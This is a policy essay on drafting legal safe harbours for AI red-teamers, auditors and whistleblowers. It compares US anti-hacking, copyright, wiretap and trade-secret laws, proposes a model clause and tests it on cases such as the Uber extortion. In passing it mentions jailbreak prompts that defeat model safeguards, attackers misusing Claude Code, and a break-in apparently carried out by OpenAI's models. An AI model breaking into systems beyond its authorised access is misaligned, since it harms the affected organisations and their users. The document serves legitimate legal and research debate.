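In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes it as consolidating earlier proposals on AI, cybersecurity, trade and research. That description mentions no penalty or protection for adversarial testing. In a bill this broad, the treatment of researchers who do such testing would depend on how the bill defines unauthorised access and misuse.

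Senator Mark Warner's draft, released on June 29, could help people who audit websites. It would let individuals choose an AI agent to act for them online and require platforms with at least 50 million American users to give the agent access on fair terms. A volunteer could in principle send an agent to record which advertisements she sees, and the platform could not change its terms of use just to keep the agent out. But the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and could use her data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service. Facebook cited privacy when it shut down the accounts of the people behind Ad Observer. A platform could make a similar argument under Warner's draft unless the final text treated research as part of the service the volunteer had asked for.

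## Drafting features that protect evaluators and whistleblowers

Legislators who want to protect evaluators and whistleblowers can narrow what a law forbids, add a protection to it, or limit how companies enforce it. The table compares the basic American rules they would change, using the five parts of a statute.

| Law | Prohibited act | Whose permission counts | State of mind | Who may bring a case | Penalties |
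|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, paragraph (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Usually the computer's owner | Intent to access | Prosecutors; anyone with enough loss, usually $5,000 | Up to a year in prison for a basic first offence; compensation |
| Section 1201 | Bypassing a lock on a copyrighted work; offering tools for it | The copyright owner | None for a lawsuit; wilfulness and a profit motive for a crime | Prosecutors; anyone injured | Up to five years in prison; $200 to $2,500 per act |
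| Wiretap Act | Acquiring a communication with a device; disclosing or using it | One participant, or all of them in some states | Intent | Prosecutors; victims | Up to five years in prison; $10,000 or more |
| DTSA | Acquiring a secret improperly, or disclosing or using it without consent | The secret's owner | Knowledge or reason to know | The owner; prosecutors for a related crime | Losses and gains, tripled for malice; up to ten years in prison for the crime |
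| Terms of service | Whatever the company forbids | The company | None | The company | Compensation; loss of the account |

A good motive alone does not defeat a claim under any of these rules, and most of them require someone else's permission. The Wiretap Act is the main exception, because a tester who takes part in a conversation can often give consent herself.

None of the four state frontier AI laws contains a safe harbour for researchers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined SB 53's approach, had recommended one for outside evaluators, like the one that security testers have. States can add protections to their own laws, but only Congress can change the federal statutes in the table.

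### Narrowing the offence

A law can punish unauthorised access alone, as Germany's does, or it can also require harm or an intent to cause it. A harm requirement would have given Missouri little ground for threatening Josh Renaud, who damaged nothing. But someone who reads a stranger's medical records also damages nothing, and an owner may notice an intruder before the intruder can do anything beyond gaining access. Legislators can deal with both problems by counting the exposure or needless copying of personal data as harm. Courts can infer intent from what the accused did, such as offering the data for sale.

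The statute also has to define harm, because companies define it broadly. IBM (2025) bases its safe harbour policy on the usual definition of good-faith research, which requires testers to avoid harm to individuals and the public, but adds "and IBM". An accurate report of a serious flaw can harm IBM's sales, so a researcher could arguably lose her protection for making one. The statute's definition of harm should exclude lost sales, bad publicity and the cost of fixing the flaw.

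A law can define authorisation by technical barriers or by the owner's written rules. Aaron's Law, a bill that Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced in 2013, would have limited unauthorised access to knowingly getting around a technical or physical measure that keeps people out. Congress never passed it. This test gives people clearer warning, because they notice a login page more readily than a clause in a long contract. But customers whose data a company leaves unprotected lose the criminal law's help through no fault of their own. A separate offence of collecting strangers' records in order to exploit them would cover most of that gap.

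A statute that uses a barrier test should specify that a barrier controls entry to a computer, an account or stored data, and that a limit on what an AI model will answer does not count. A model's refusal is in a sense a technical measure, so a careless definition could treat every jailbreak prompt as unauthorized access.

The definition of a cyberattack in AI laws should also depend on authorisation, as it does in Connecticut. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois depend instead on whether a model acted without meaningful human oversight. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that an AI agent may also work unsupervised when it scans a network with the client's approval. In those three states, such a scan falls outside the definition only if it causes too little harm to qualify.

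Legislators can also specify that breaking terms of service does not by itself make access unauthorised. The Justice Department already tells its prosecutors this, but an amended CFAA would also bind judges and private plaintiffs. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) suggests that researchers' biggest problem with AI companies' terms may be how much they differ. For instance, Anthropic's rule against deceptive techniques creates uncertainty for psychologists, whose experiments often involve deception. If criminal law relied on such terms, what counted as a crime would vary from one chatbot to another.

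Companies can answer that written rules are sometimes the only way to warn users away from something dangerous. But they could still enforce those rules by closing accounts and suing for breach of contract. Cease-and-desist letters are harder to address, since some courts already treat them as ending permission. One compromise would let a letter end permission to use a private account but not to read public pages.

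### Exclusion or defence

A narrower offence also benefits people with no good purpose, so legislators may prefer to keep the offence broad and protect research separately. An exclusion from the offence would protect a researcher earlier than an affirmative defence would. Prosecutors object that an exclusion would make them prove a negative about another person's motives. A law could instead require the accused to produce some evidence of research, such as a dated test plan or a report to the company, and then require the prosecutor to disprove the claim of research. Peter Menell proposed something similar for trade secret suits.

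Exclusions work best when they depend on facts that outsiders can check. An investigator can find out whether a page was public or when the company received a report. Motive is much harder to check during an investigation, so critics expected searches to continue under the German draft.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would leave the burden on the tester. Their main proposal is that independent auditors should examine AI companies using non-public information. They worry that auditors, who have far less money than the companies, will refuse to examine the riskiest models. For example, a company might sue over an honest audit that caused its share price to fall. They therefore recommend a safe harbour for auditors and other good-faith researchers, on these terms:

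- Testers work in good faith under disclosed rules of engagement. These could draw on the standards of a new body that oversees auditors.
- Testers disclose flaws responsibly, do not take or misuse sensitive information, and avoid conduct that would independently break the law.
- The protection covers account suspensions and loss of access as well as legal claims.
- Nobody gets blanket immunity. Testers must show that they met the conditions, and a decision on this can wait until a dispute arises.

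The condition against independently breaking the law could undo much of the protection. The law on testing is unsettled, so a researcher may not know whether she has broken some other rule, such as a state's law on recording calls. The copyright exemption for security research had a similar condition until 2021. A better condition would withhold protection only from the unlawful act.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit should have covered. This is a good reason to limit the safe harbour to legal claims over the testing and the resulting criticism. An auditor who carelessly declares a dangerous model safe should remain liable to the people it injures.

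Other proposals differ over who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company does not have sole discretion. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that protection should apply by default, including to work done before the researcher accepts any terms, and that companies may not remove it retroactively. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the agreement between developer and evaluator include a safe harbour specifying which activities are protected and when protection ends. That gives both sides certainty, but it makes agreements more complex and costly to negotiate, and it does not help researchers who have no agreement.

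A statute would apply whether or not companies were willing to make such promises. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that in July 2023 many AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, the companies had kept the pledge unevenly.

### Who and what the protection covers

Eligibility can depend on what people do or on who they are. Longpre and colleagues prefer to base legal protection on conduct, following a 2022 Knight Institute proposal for research on social media. Under this approach, anyone may rely on the protection if they can later justify their actions in court. Status is easier to check in advance than conduct. In draft guidance, NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that developers give "verified organizations" early access to models that can find software flaws. The disclose.io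 review warns that rules like this favour institutions over independent researchers.

Developers have to decide whether to answer a request for attack code before a court can judge the user's conduct. They can reasonably use a person's status to decide who gets sensitive access, as long as status does not also determine who is liable afterwards. Companies should still publish their criteria, as disclose.io recommends, so that someone without an institutional affiliation can qualify. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes.

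The protection also has to cover tests for problems other than security flaws, which the Justice Department's charging policy may not cover. Longpre and colleagues would protect tests for behaviour that the developer's usage policy forbids. That standard adapts to new problems, but a developer can shrink the protection by adopting a permissive policy. A statute could instead cover tests for any behaviour that may injure, deceive or unfairly disadvantage people.

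With a scope that broad, almost any user could claim to be testing something, but the conditions on conduct would still exclude most impostors. People also disagree about what counts as bias, though protecting a test does not require anyone to accept its conclusions.

Laws need separate wording to protect people who use a model to test other systems. Disclose.io wants each frontier AI law to state that it does not require developers to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is allowed to test. It expects legislative staff to object that the laws already require no such thing, and replies that the sentence would give a developer's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers such requests. Hugging Face has already had this problem. When its staff investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial models' safeguards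 blocked their first attempts at analysis, and the staff had to use an open-weight model on their own machines.

A researcher may also need to write software that generates jailbreak prompts, share it with colleagues and publish the results. The copyright exemptions do not cover tools, and Belgium lets researchers publish only with official agreement. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers who are unsure of the rules sometimes share their findings only with close contacts, which makes results harder to reproduce and can delay warnings to the public.

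Criminals can download published tools too, so a statute should exclude software designed or marketed mainly for crime from its protection. It should also prevent prosecutors from treating possession of an ordinary tool alone as a sign of bad intent, as a prosecutor did with a decompiler in the Modern Solution trial. And it should protect people who help, such as the professor who confirmed Renaud's finding, if they meet the same conditions.

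### Lawsuits, contracts and accounts

Companies can sue or threaten to sue even when no prosecutor would bring charges. Abolishing private lawsuits would solve that problem but leave victims of real intrusions without compensation. Congress could instead limit the losses that count under the CFAA to technical harm, as some courts have done since 2021, and exclude the cost of assessing a researcher's report. Companies would object that they have to check what a stranger saw in their systems, which is expensive. A researcher can reduce that expense by handing over her logs, so the law could make this a condition of her protection.

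Even a researcher who would win at trial may be unable to afford one. California's anti-SLAPP law helps by allowing early dismissal, but a company can avoid it by sending disputes to another state, as X did. A federal rule would prevent that. Early dismissal can be unfair to a company that does not yet know what the defendant took, which was Unum's situation when it sued Timothy Loftus. In such cases, the judge could allow a short inquiry limited to what the defendant took.

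None of this helps someone who has received only a threatening letter, because the company can back down before a court rules, as the recording industry did with Edward Felten. A statute could let the recipient of a written threat seek a ruling that her work is lawful and recover her legal fees even if the company withdraws the threat. Companies would probably then send fewer letters and hold back some justified ones, so judges should award fees only where the threat had no reasonable basis.

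Contract terms can undo the protections a statute provides. The Consumer Review Fairness Act already voids standard terms that forbid reviews, and a similar rule could void terms that forbid good-faith testing or publishing its results. Developers can reasonably object to extending this rule to every agreement, because they would show evaluators less before release if evaluators could not promise confidentiality. In individually negotiated agreements, the rule could therefore void only clauses that block reports to officials or let the developer veto critical findings.

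A ban on suing researchers does not restore their accounts if a company closes them. Forcing a company to serve a user it suspects of building a weapon would be reckless, so a statute should allow immediate suspension. It could then require the company to give reasons, submit to an independent review within a fixed time, and reinstate the researcher if they met the statute's conditions. Reviews cost money, and people who run thousands of fraudulent accounts might abuse them. Requiring applicants to identify themselves and describe their study would deter most of those people. The statute could also limit these duties to large frontier developers, whose models researchers often cannot study without an account.

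The protection has to cover several laws, because a company that cannot sue under one may sue under another. In 2018 Daniel Etcovich and Thyla van der Merwe proposed a single safe harbour from the CFAA and Section 1201, and Congress could extend the idea to wiretap, trade secret and contract claims. A clause that broad could deprive bystanders of their privacy rights. To avoid this, Congress could bar claims by prosecutors and by the company whose product was tested, but let people sue if the researcher exposed their data or conversations.

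Federal bills could also remove protections that states have already passed. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), the advocate Brad Carson complains that the Great American AI Act turns the floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers. Companies have a fair case against complying with fifty different safety regimes, but it is weaker for whistleblower laws because a company complies with them simply by not retaliating, as Bullock and Arnold observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). A federal bill could therefore expressly preserve state protections for whistleblowers and researchers.

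### Protecting insiders

Outside testing cannot replace reports from staff. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5 per cent. Those figures may not apply to AI safety, but employees are often the only people who see a test result before a release.

Many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that users could get its new model to carry out devastating cyberattacks. It adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misrepresents the results and releases the model. When they wrote in 2025, it was doubtful that any of this was illegal. SB 53 might now prohibit the false statements, but it might not prohibit releasing the model with weak safeguards.

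The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal employees have had this standard for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed protections nearly identical to the Act's as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

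The main worry about protecting such reports is that a disgruntled employee could use a vague fear as a pretext for giving secrets to a competitor. The bill limits this risk by protecting only reports to officials or within the company, and Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative fears. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the bill over California's law because the bill covers more people and more kinds of disclosure while protecting employers' legitimate interests.

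Supporters of the bill differ over its current wording, which protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Bullock and Arnold describe this phrase without objecting to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete it. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that the company could cite any cosmetic measure as its response. Although officials have less need to hear about a danger the company is already fixing, deleting the phrase seems better because an engineer may not know what senior managers are doing about her warning.

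Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws. The bill covers only federal law, but the most specific duties on American frontier developers come from the states.

An employee who reports a danger usually needs documents to show that it is real. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who acquire or access the information they report, unless doing so was a crime in its own right (eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*). The protection therefore depends on how broadly each country's hacking law defines unauthorised access. Linwei Ding's theft of Google's AI secrets shows that companies have good reason to resist a general right to copy files. A narrower rule could protect an employee who copies only documents that she can open in her ordinary work and that are relevant to the danger, and who gives them only to a lawyer or an official.

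These protections often don't cover outside evaluators. A researcher at a testing institute may discover that a developer reported its results selectively, but she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone given access by a developer, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or safety information. They would also treat any organisation that can influence her work under a contract as her employer for this purpose.

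Supporters of wider whistleblower coverage cite the history of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary, and Congress later amended the law. A developer might respond to wider coverage by giving fewer outsiders access, but its only duty to them would be not to retaliate. A researcher who tests a public chatbot without an agreement would still need the separate safe harbour.

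The most disputed question is whether to protect insiders who go to the press. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not protect them. Gitau and colleagues would, if earlier reports had produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the insiders reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believed that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Their proposal would not protect disclosures of classified information.

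A company can't retrieve a secret once a newspaper has published it, and a frightened employee may be wrong about the danger, so it makes sense to make publication a last resort. But if the law never protects publication, officials who ignore a warning face little pressure to act. Gitau and colleagues call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law, but some federal employees already have it. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about planned cuts to security on flights.

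The law also has to address the equity and visas that companies can threaten to take away. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The bill would award double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes unvested shares. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence that makes clawing back equity unlawful retaliation. Many employees also depend on the company for their visas, so Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation. They would presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption might protect an underperforming employee who files a report just before her dismissal, but the company should have records of her earlier performance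 to rebut it.

An employee may never learn about these rights if her contract requires her to stay silent. Gitau and colleagues would therefore go beyond the bill's ban on waivers and forbid companies to impose or maintain agreements that an employee could reasonably read as a ban on reporting, as the SEC's rule does for securities violations. Companies would have to review their standard contracts, but they could solve most of the problem by adding a clear exception for protected reports.

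### Findings too dangerous to publish

Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish. This practice works less well for some AI findings. A prompt that gets one model to explain how to make a pathogen may also work on other companies' models, and nobody can fix the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Brundage and colleagues note that in fields like biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information that evaluators should not publish widely.

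A statute can set different rules for reporting that a safeguard failed and for publishing how to get past it. A researcher could always disclose the failure, what kind of harm it allowed, when she told the company and whether the company responded. To keep her protection, she would have to withhold the working prompt and the output if publishing them would materially help someone cause mass casualties. In the United States, a condition on a safe harbour would probably survive a free speech challenge more easily than a ban on publishing.

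Companies would be tempted to call embarrassing findings dangerous. Sequoia, for example, threatened to act against anyone who published how its voting machines behaved. Someone outside the company should therefore decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish, with a short deadline and a right of appeal. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal a flaw without notice from the company. A statute should prevent companies from using coordination to delay publication indefinitely.

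Withholding details also makes it hard for readers to tell whether a finding is true. The researcher could give the full record to a second qualified laboratory, which would confirm the result without publishing the method. For formal audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary, the auditor attest to its fairness, and an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. An independent researcher would need a cheaper process, perhaps run by a public body that already handles software flaws.

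### Bystanders' data and false claims of research

Under the usual rule, a researcher who comes across personal data must stop, report it and delete every copy. This protects the people in the data, but it can destroy her only proof of the flaw. A better rule would let her keep the minimum evidence, such as one record with the names masked, until the company confirms the flaw or a dispute ends. The people whose data she kept would bear some risk, so they should keep their right to sue if she is careless.

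Criminals will also claim to be researchers, as the attackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 did. No definition can prevent this, so the protection should depend on evidence that is hard to fake afterwards. A researcher could send a short description of her study to a neutral body before she begins, and a court could compare it with her logs. Longpre and colleagues have sketched a pre-registration process for company access programmes. Compulsory registration would exclude people who find flaws by accident, so registering should count in a researcher's favour without being required. Researchers should lose the protection if they demand money for silence, sell the data or use a model's outputs to train a competitor.

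### Who chooses the critics

Several proposals would have officials license or accredit evaluators. Under the Great American AI Act, "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would audit developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the act's "aggressive auditing regime". A New York bill, S 10373, would require large developers to hire outside verifiers, whom the state would accredit from 2029.

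The case for a licence is partly financial. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that small organisations such as METR do the strongest independent work and depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal role would bring them money and staff, and accreditation would help customers tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

But whoever controls the list can keep critics off it. Payment can also weaken scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a Politico report that Anthropic's draft federal bill would let labs pay the evaluators who assess them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator hoping for repeat business might still be lenient. The risk grows if approval also gives the developer legal protection. Axios' *Bill spotlight*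 (2025) describes a plan by the non-profit Fathom to give some legal immunity to companies that prove they meet safety standards, so a lenient panel could help a company in court.

Brundage and colleagues support accreditation but want safeguards against capture. They propose an oversight body with varied funding and significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove its board members. Auditors would also have to go through a cooling-off period when moving to or from AI companies. The FRONTIER Act takes a lighter approach. It requires Congress's own auditors to report each year on whether the audit industry remains independent (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

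The field is so small that cooling-off periods would exclude people it needs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, calls for a stronger evaluation ecosystem in California. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate and spread expertise, but they leave fewer experienced people with no ties to a developer or a regulator.

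Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take part in audits in limited roles, and their safe harbour also covers independent researchers. But the safe harbour's conditions could refer to the oversight body's best practices, which an unaffiliated tester might find hard to meet. Disclose.io wants New York to ensure that accreditation does not become the only way to get access to models. Legislators can address both concerns by reserving confidential company records for accredited auditors and protecting anyone who tests a public model responsibly.

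## A model clause tested on real cases

Drafting features that look sensible separately can conflict in the same text, so the clause below combines several of them. It is an original illustration that no legislature has proposed. It would have to be a federal law, because a state cannot limit claims under federal statutes.

### The clause

> **1. Definition.** Protected evaluation means testing or studying an AI system to find, confirm or report a fault that may injure, deceive or unfairly disadvantage people, and publishing the results. It includes writing prompts meant to defeat the system's safeguards, reporting a fault found by accident, and helping another person do any of these things.
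>
> **2. Conditions.** Evaluation is protected only if the person:
>
> (a) does only what is reasonably necessary to find, confirm and document the fault;
>
> (b) does not enter a computer, account or store of data that is closed to them, except to confirm that a password exposed to the public or supplied with a product opens it;
>
> (c) keeps other people's private data only as proof, and publishes none of it;
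>
> (d) tells the developer before publishing any detail that would let others exploit the fault, allows up to 90 days for a fix, and never publishes a detail that would materially help someone cause mass casualties;
>
> (e) does not demand money for silence or for deleting data, sell private data, or use a system's outputs to train a competing model.
>
> **3. Effect.** Protected evaluation is not an offence, and it gives the developer or owner of the system no claim under anti-hacking, circumvention, wiretap, trade secret or contract law. Once a person produces some evidence of evaluation, the accuser must prove that the person broke a condition. Protection depends on what the person did at the time, and no contract or later agreement can add or remove it. Anyone whose private data or conversation the person exposed keeps their own claim.
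>
> **4. Accounts.** A large developer may suspend an account at once. It must give reasons within 7 days and complete an independent review within 30. If it offers no review, the person may continue from one other account in their own name. If the reviewer finds that the evaluation was protected, the developer must restore access.
>
> **5. Insiders.** An employee, contractor or outside evaluator who reasonably believes that an AI system poses a substantial and specific danger, or that its developer has broken the law, may disclose what is needed to show this to a lawyer, a public official or a manager. They may tell the press or the public if an earlier report has brought no adequate action within 90 days, or if serious harm is imminent. Paragraph 3 applies to these disclosures. Nobody may punish a person for making them, including by withholding equity or visa sponsorship.

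| Words in the clause | What they are for |
|---|---|
| "injure, deceive or unfairly disadvantage" | Cover tests for bias and dangerous advice as well as security flaws |
| "prompts meant to defeat the system's safeguards" | Stop a company from treating a jailbreak prompt as a break-in |
| "found by accident" | Cover people who were not looking for a flaw |
| "helping another person" | Cover experts who confirm a finding |
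| "no more than is reasonably necessary" | Allow a tester to open a record but not to copy the database |
| "exposed to the public or supplied with a product" | Let a finder check that a leaked password works, and no more |
| "only as proof" | Limit the risk to bystanders without destroying the evidence |
| "up to 90 days" | Give the developer time for a fix but no veto |
| "mass casualties" | Keep a working recipe private while the tester reports that the safeguard failed |
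| "money for silence", "competing model" | Exclude extortion and distillation, but not salaries, bounties or reporters' fees |
| "not an offence" | Make research an exclusion from the offence, not an affirmative defence |
| "some evidence of evaluation" | Require more than a bare claim to be a researcher |
| "at the time" | Prevent the two sides from relabelling an intrusion afterwards |
| "keeps their own claim" | Preserve the rights of people whose data the tester exposed |
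| "suspend an account at once" | Let a developer act before it is sure of misuse |
| "in their own name" | Separate a returning evaluator from someone running hidden accounts |
| "substantial and specific danger" | Protect a warning without requiring a forecast of deaths |
| "an earlier report" | Make the press a last resort |

### Three drafts and eight cases

The test compares this clause (draft C) with two simpler approaches. Draft A keeps the protection from claims and the account review, but replaces the definition, the conditions and the insiders' paragraph with one rule that protects testing or disclosure if the owner of the system or information has authorised it. Draft B is a policy under which prosecutors decline to charge conduct that meets the definition in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. The test generously assumes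 that state prosecutors also follow this policy and that it applies to every law in paragraph 3.

Six of the eight people or groups in the table deserve protection, and the last two, the impostors, do not. The cases of the banned evaluator and the distilling rival already involve AI. The table moves the other six to an AI setting but keeps whatever caused the legal trouble. A draft counts as protecting people if it would probably defeat the threat, ban, lawsuit or prosecution they faced.

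| Case | Facts in an AI setting | Should the law protect them? | A: authorisation | B: restraint | C: model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten's paper | A company invites attacks on its watermark for AI-made recordings, then threatens the team that wants to publish | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Ad Observatory | Volunteers share the advertisements a chatbot shows them; the company orders the researchers to stop and closes their accounts | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes |
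| Burke's streams | A journalist uses a login published by mistake to find live feeds of an AI company's tests, and records a failure it had hidden; prosecutors charge him | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |
| Shultz's report | An employee tells a regulator, and later a reporter, that a developer misstates its safety results; its lawyers threaten him | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes |
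| Modern Solution contractor | A programmer repairing a client's chatbot finds the supplier's password, sees other customers' chats and reports it; prosecutors charge him | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| Banned evaluator | A developer bans her for jailbreak prompts and offers no review; she opens a second account in her own name | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Uber intruders | Thieves copy users' chats with stolen keys and demand money, which the company calls a bug bounty | No | No | No | No |
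| Distilling rival | A competitor collects millions of answers to train its own model and calls this safety research | No | No | No | No |
| **People wrongly left exposed** | | | **6** | **5** | **1** |
| **People wrongly protected** | | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Draft A gives the right result only for the two impostors, whom a law that protected nobody would also exclude. Felten's team comes closest to qualifying, because the music industry had invited the attack. But in its letter, the industry treated publication as outside the invitation, and draft A lets the owner decide how far its permission extends. Shultz also fails, because no company would authorise what he told a reporter.

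Draft B restrains only prosecutors, and companies made four of the five threats it doesn't cover. The fifth came from prosecutors, who charged Burke almost two years after the policy took effect. The policy requires them to consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge, but it restrains them only from charging security research, and Burke was looking for news. Draft B could protect the Modern Solution contractor, because he was prosecuted, but only if the prosecutor accepted that he acted "solely" to investigate or correct a security flaw, when he had started out repairing a client's software.

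### The Uber payment

The Uber case shows why the owner's permission is a poor test of who deserves protection. In October 2016, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre used stolen credentials to reach data that Uber stored with Amazon's cloud service. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025) describes how hackers entered Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and found the access keys there. They downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The files held 57 million user records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*.

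On November 14 the men wrote to Uber under an alias, said they had found a major vulnerability, and sent a sample of the data. They wanted money to delete the rest. Uber agreed to pay $100,000 in bitcoin if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, which described the intrusion as research under Uber's bug bounty programme and left out that they had taken data. Uber paid that December. It then identified the men and had them sign again under their real names.

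On December 11, between Uber's two payments, the men tried the same thing on LinkedIn with data from more than 90,000 accounts at its training site, Lynda.com. They told LinkedIn they expected "a big payment as this was hard work for us". LinkedIn did not pay. Both men pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to commit extortion.

Uber had its own reason to describe the theft as research. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, and Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the agency about the company's data security. He helped draft the agreement and did not tell the agency about the new breach. A jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a felony.

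On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued in the *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) that the CFAA lets computer owners decide "when and on what terms to authorize access". If Uber could approve the access afterwards, there was arguably no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. McKeown wrote that a court must ask whether access was authorised when it happened, and that the crime "could not be laundered through an NDA". The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in its *Order List* (2026) of June 29.

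Draft A therefore excludes the intruders only if courts read a new statute the same way. If a judge elsewhere accepted Sullivan's argument, a company could pay a thief to stay silent and give the thief legal immunity as part of the deal. The users whose data the thief took would have no say, even though companies are, as the US attorney in the case put it, "caretakers, not the owners, of customers' personal information".

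Changing permission retroactively can also hurt honest researchers. McKeown noted that if new terms applied retroactively, a company could withdraw permission for access it had already allowed and turn a researcher into a criminal. The model clause blocks retroactive changes in either direction by fixing protection at the time of the conduct. HackerOne's safe harbour is meant to authorise researchers in advance. The court left open whether a bounty programme can do that, and a statute would settle the question.

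The model clause does not protect the intruders, and no inquiry into their motives is needed to decide that. They entered a closed data store with stolen keys, took far more than they needed to prove a flaw, and demanded money to delete what they had taken. Legitimate bounty hunters also get paid, so under the clause it matters what the money was for.

### Exposed passwords: Burke and the Modern Solution contractor

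Burke and the contractor both used a password that someone had left where others could find it. The clause protects the contractor because he used it to confirm a fault. In the AI version of his case, he opens the supplier's database, sees strangers' chats, takes screenshots and reports the problem. Paragraph 2(c) lets him keep the screenshots as proof. A stricter rule might exclude him just for seeing the data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, Portugal's exemption requires researchers not to violate protected personal data.

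The contractor went public soon after telling the company, well before 90 days had passed. He therefore keeps his protection only if the company had already fixed the fault or the blog post he contributed to did not show readers how to get into the database. His result assumes that at least one of these was true.

Paragraph 2(b) would have let Burke try the password once to confirm that it worked, but he allegedly used it to collect thousands of addresses, so the hacking charges would remain. Keys reports that he also sold at least one clip to a news organisation. The sale would not disqualify him, because the clause bars selling private data but not selling journalism. The feeds themselves needed no login, so a court might protect the recordings if he had learned the addresses some other way.

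The clause could protect Burke if it let people keep using an exposed password while looking for something the public ought to know, but that exception could also have helped the hacker behind Uber's earlier breach, in 2014. The hacker found a key in code that anyone could read on GitHub and downloaded sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. The hacker could have claimed to be checking how Uber treated its drivers, and Uber would have had to disprove it. Nobody can tell whether a locked store contains a scandal or other people's private records before opening it. Leaving Burke unprotected seems the smaller mistake, though it is still a mistake if his footage was as important as his supporters think.

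Some readers will think the law should not protect Burke at all. On that view, draft C makes no mistakes, B makes four and A makes five.

### Second accounts: the evaluator and the rival

The banned evaluator and the distilling rival both open accounts after the developer has refused them, and Draft A treats them the same. Neither has authorisation if that means the company's stated permission. If a valid login is enough, both have it, and the draft protects the rival along with the evaluator and probably the Ad Observatory.

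The clause distinguishes them by what they do. The evaluator opens one account in her own name, after the developer has offered no review. If it had offered a review, she would have had to wait for the decision. A developer worried about banned users coming back can therefore prevent it by providing the review. It may still suspend the second account immediately if her prompts look dangerous. The clause goes beyond the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, which relies on companies to restore accounts they have wrongly suspended.

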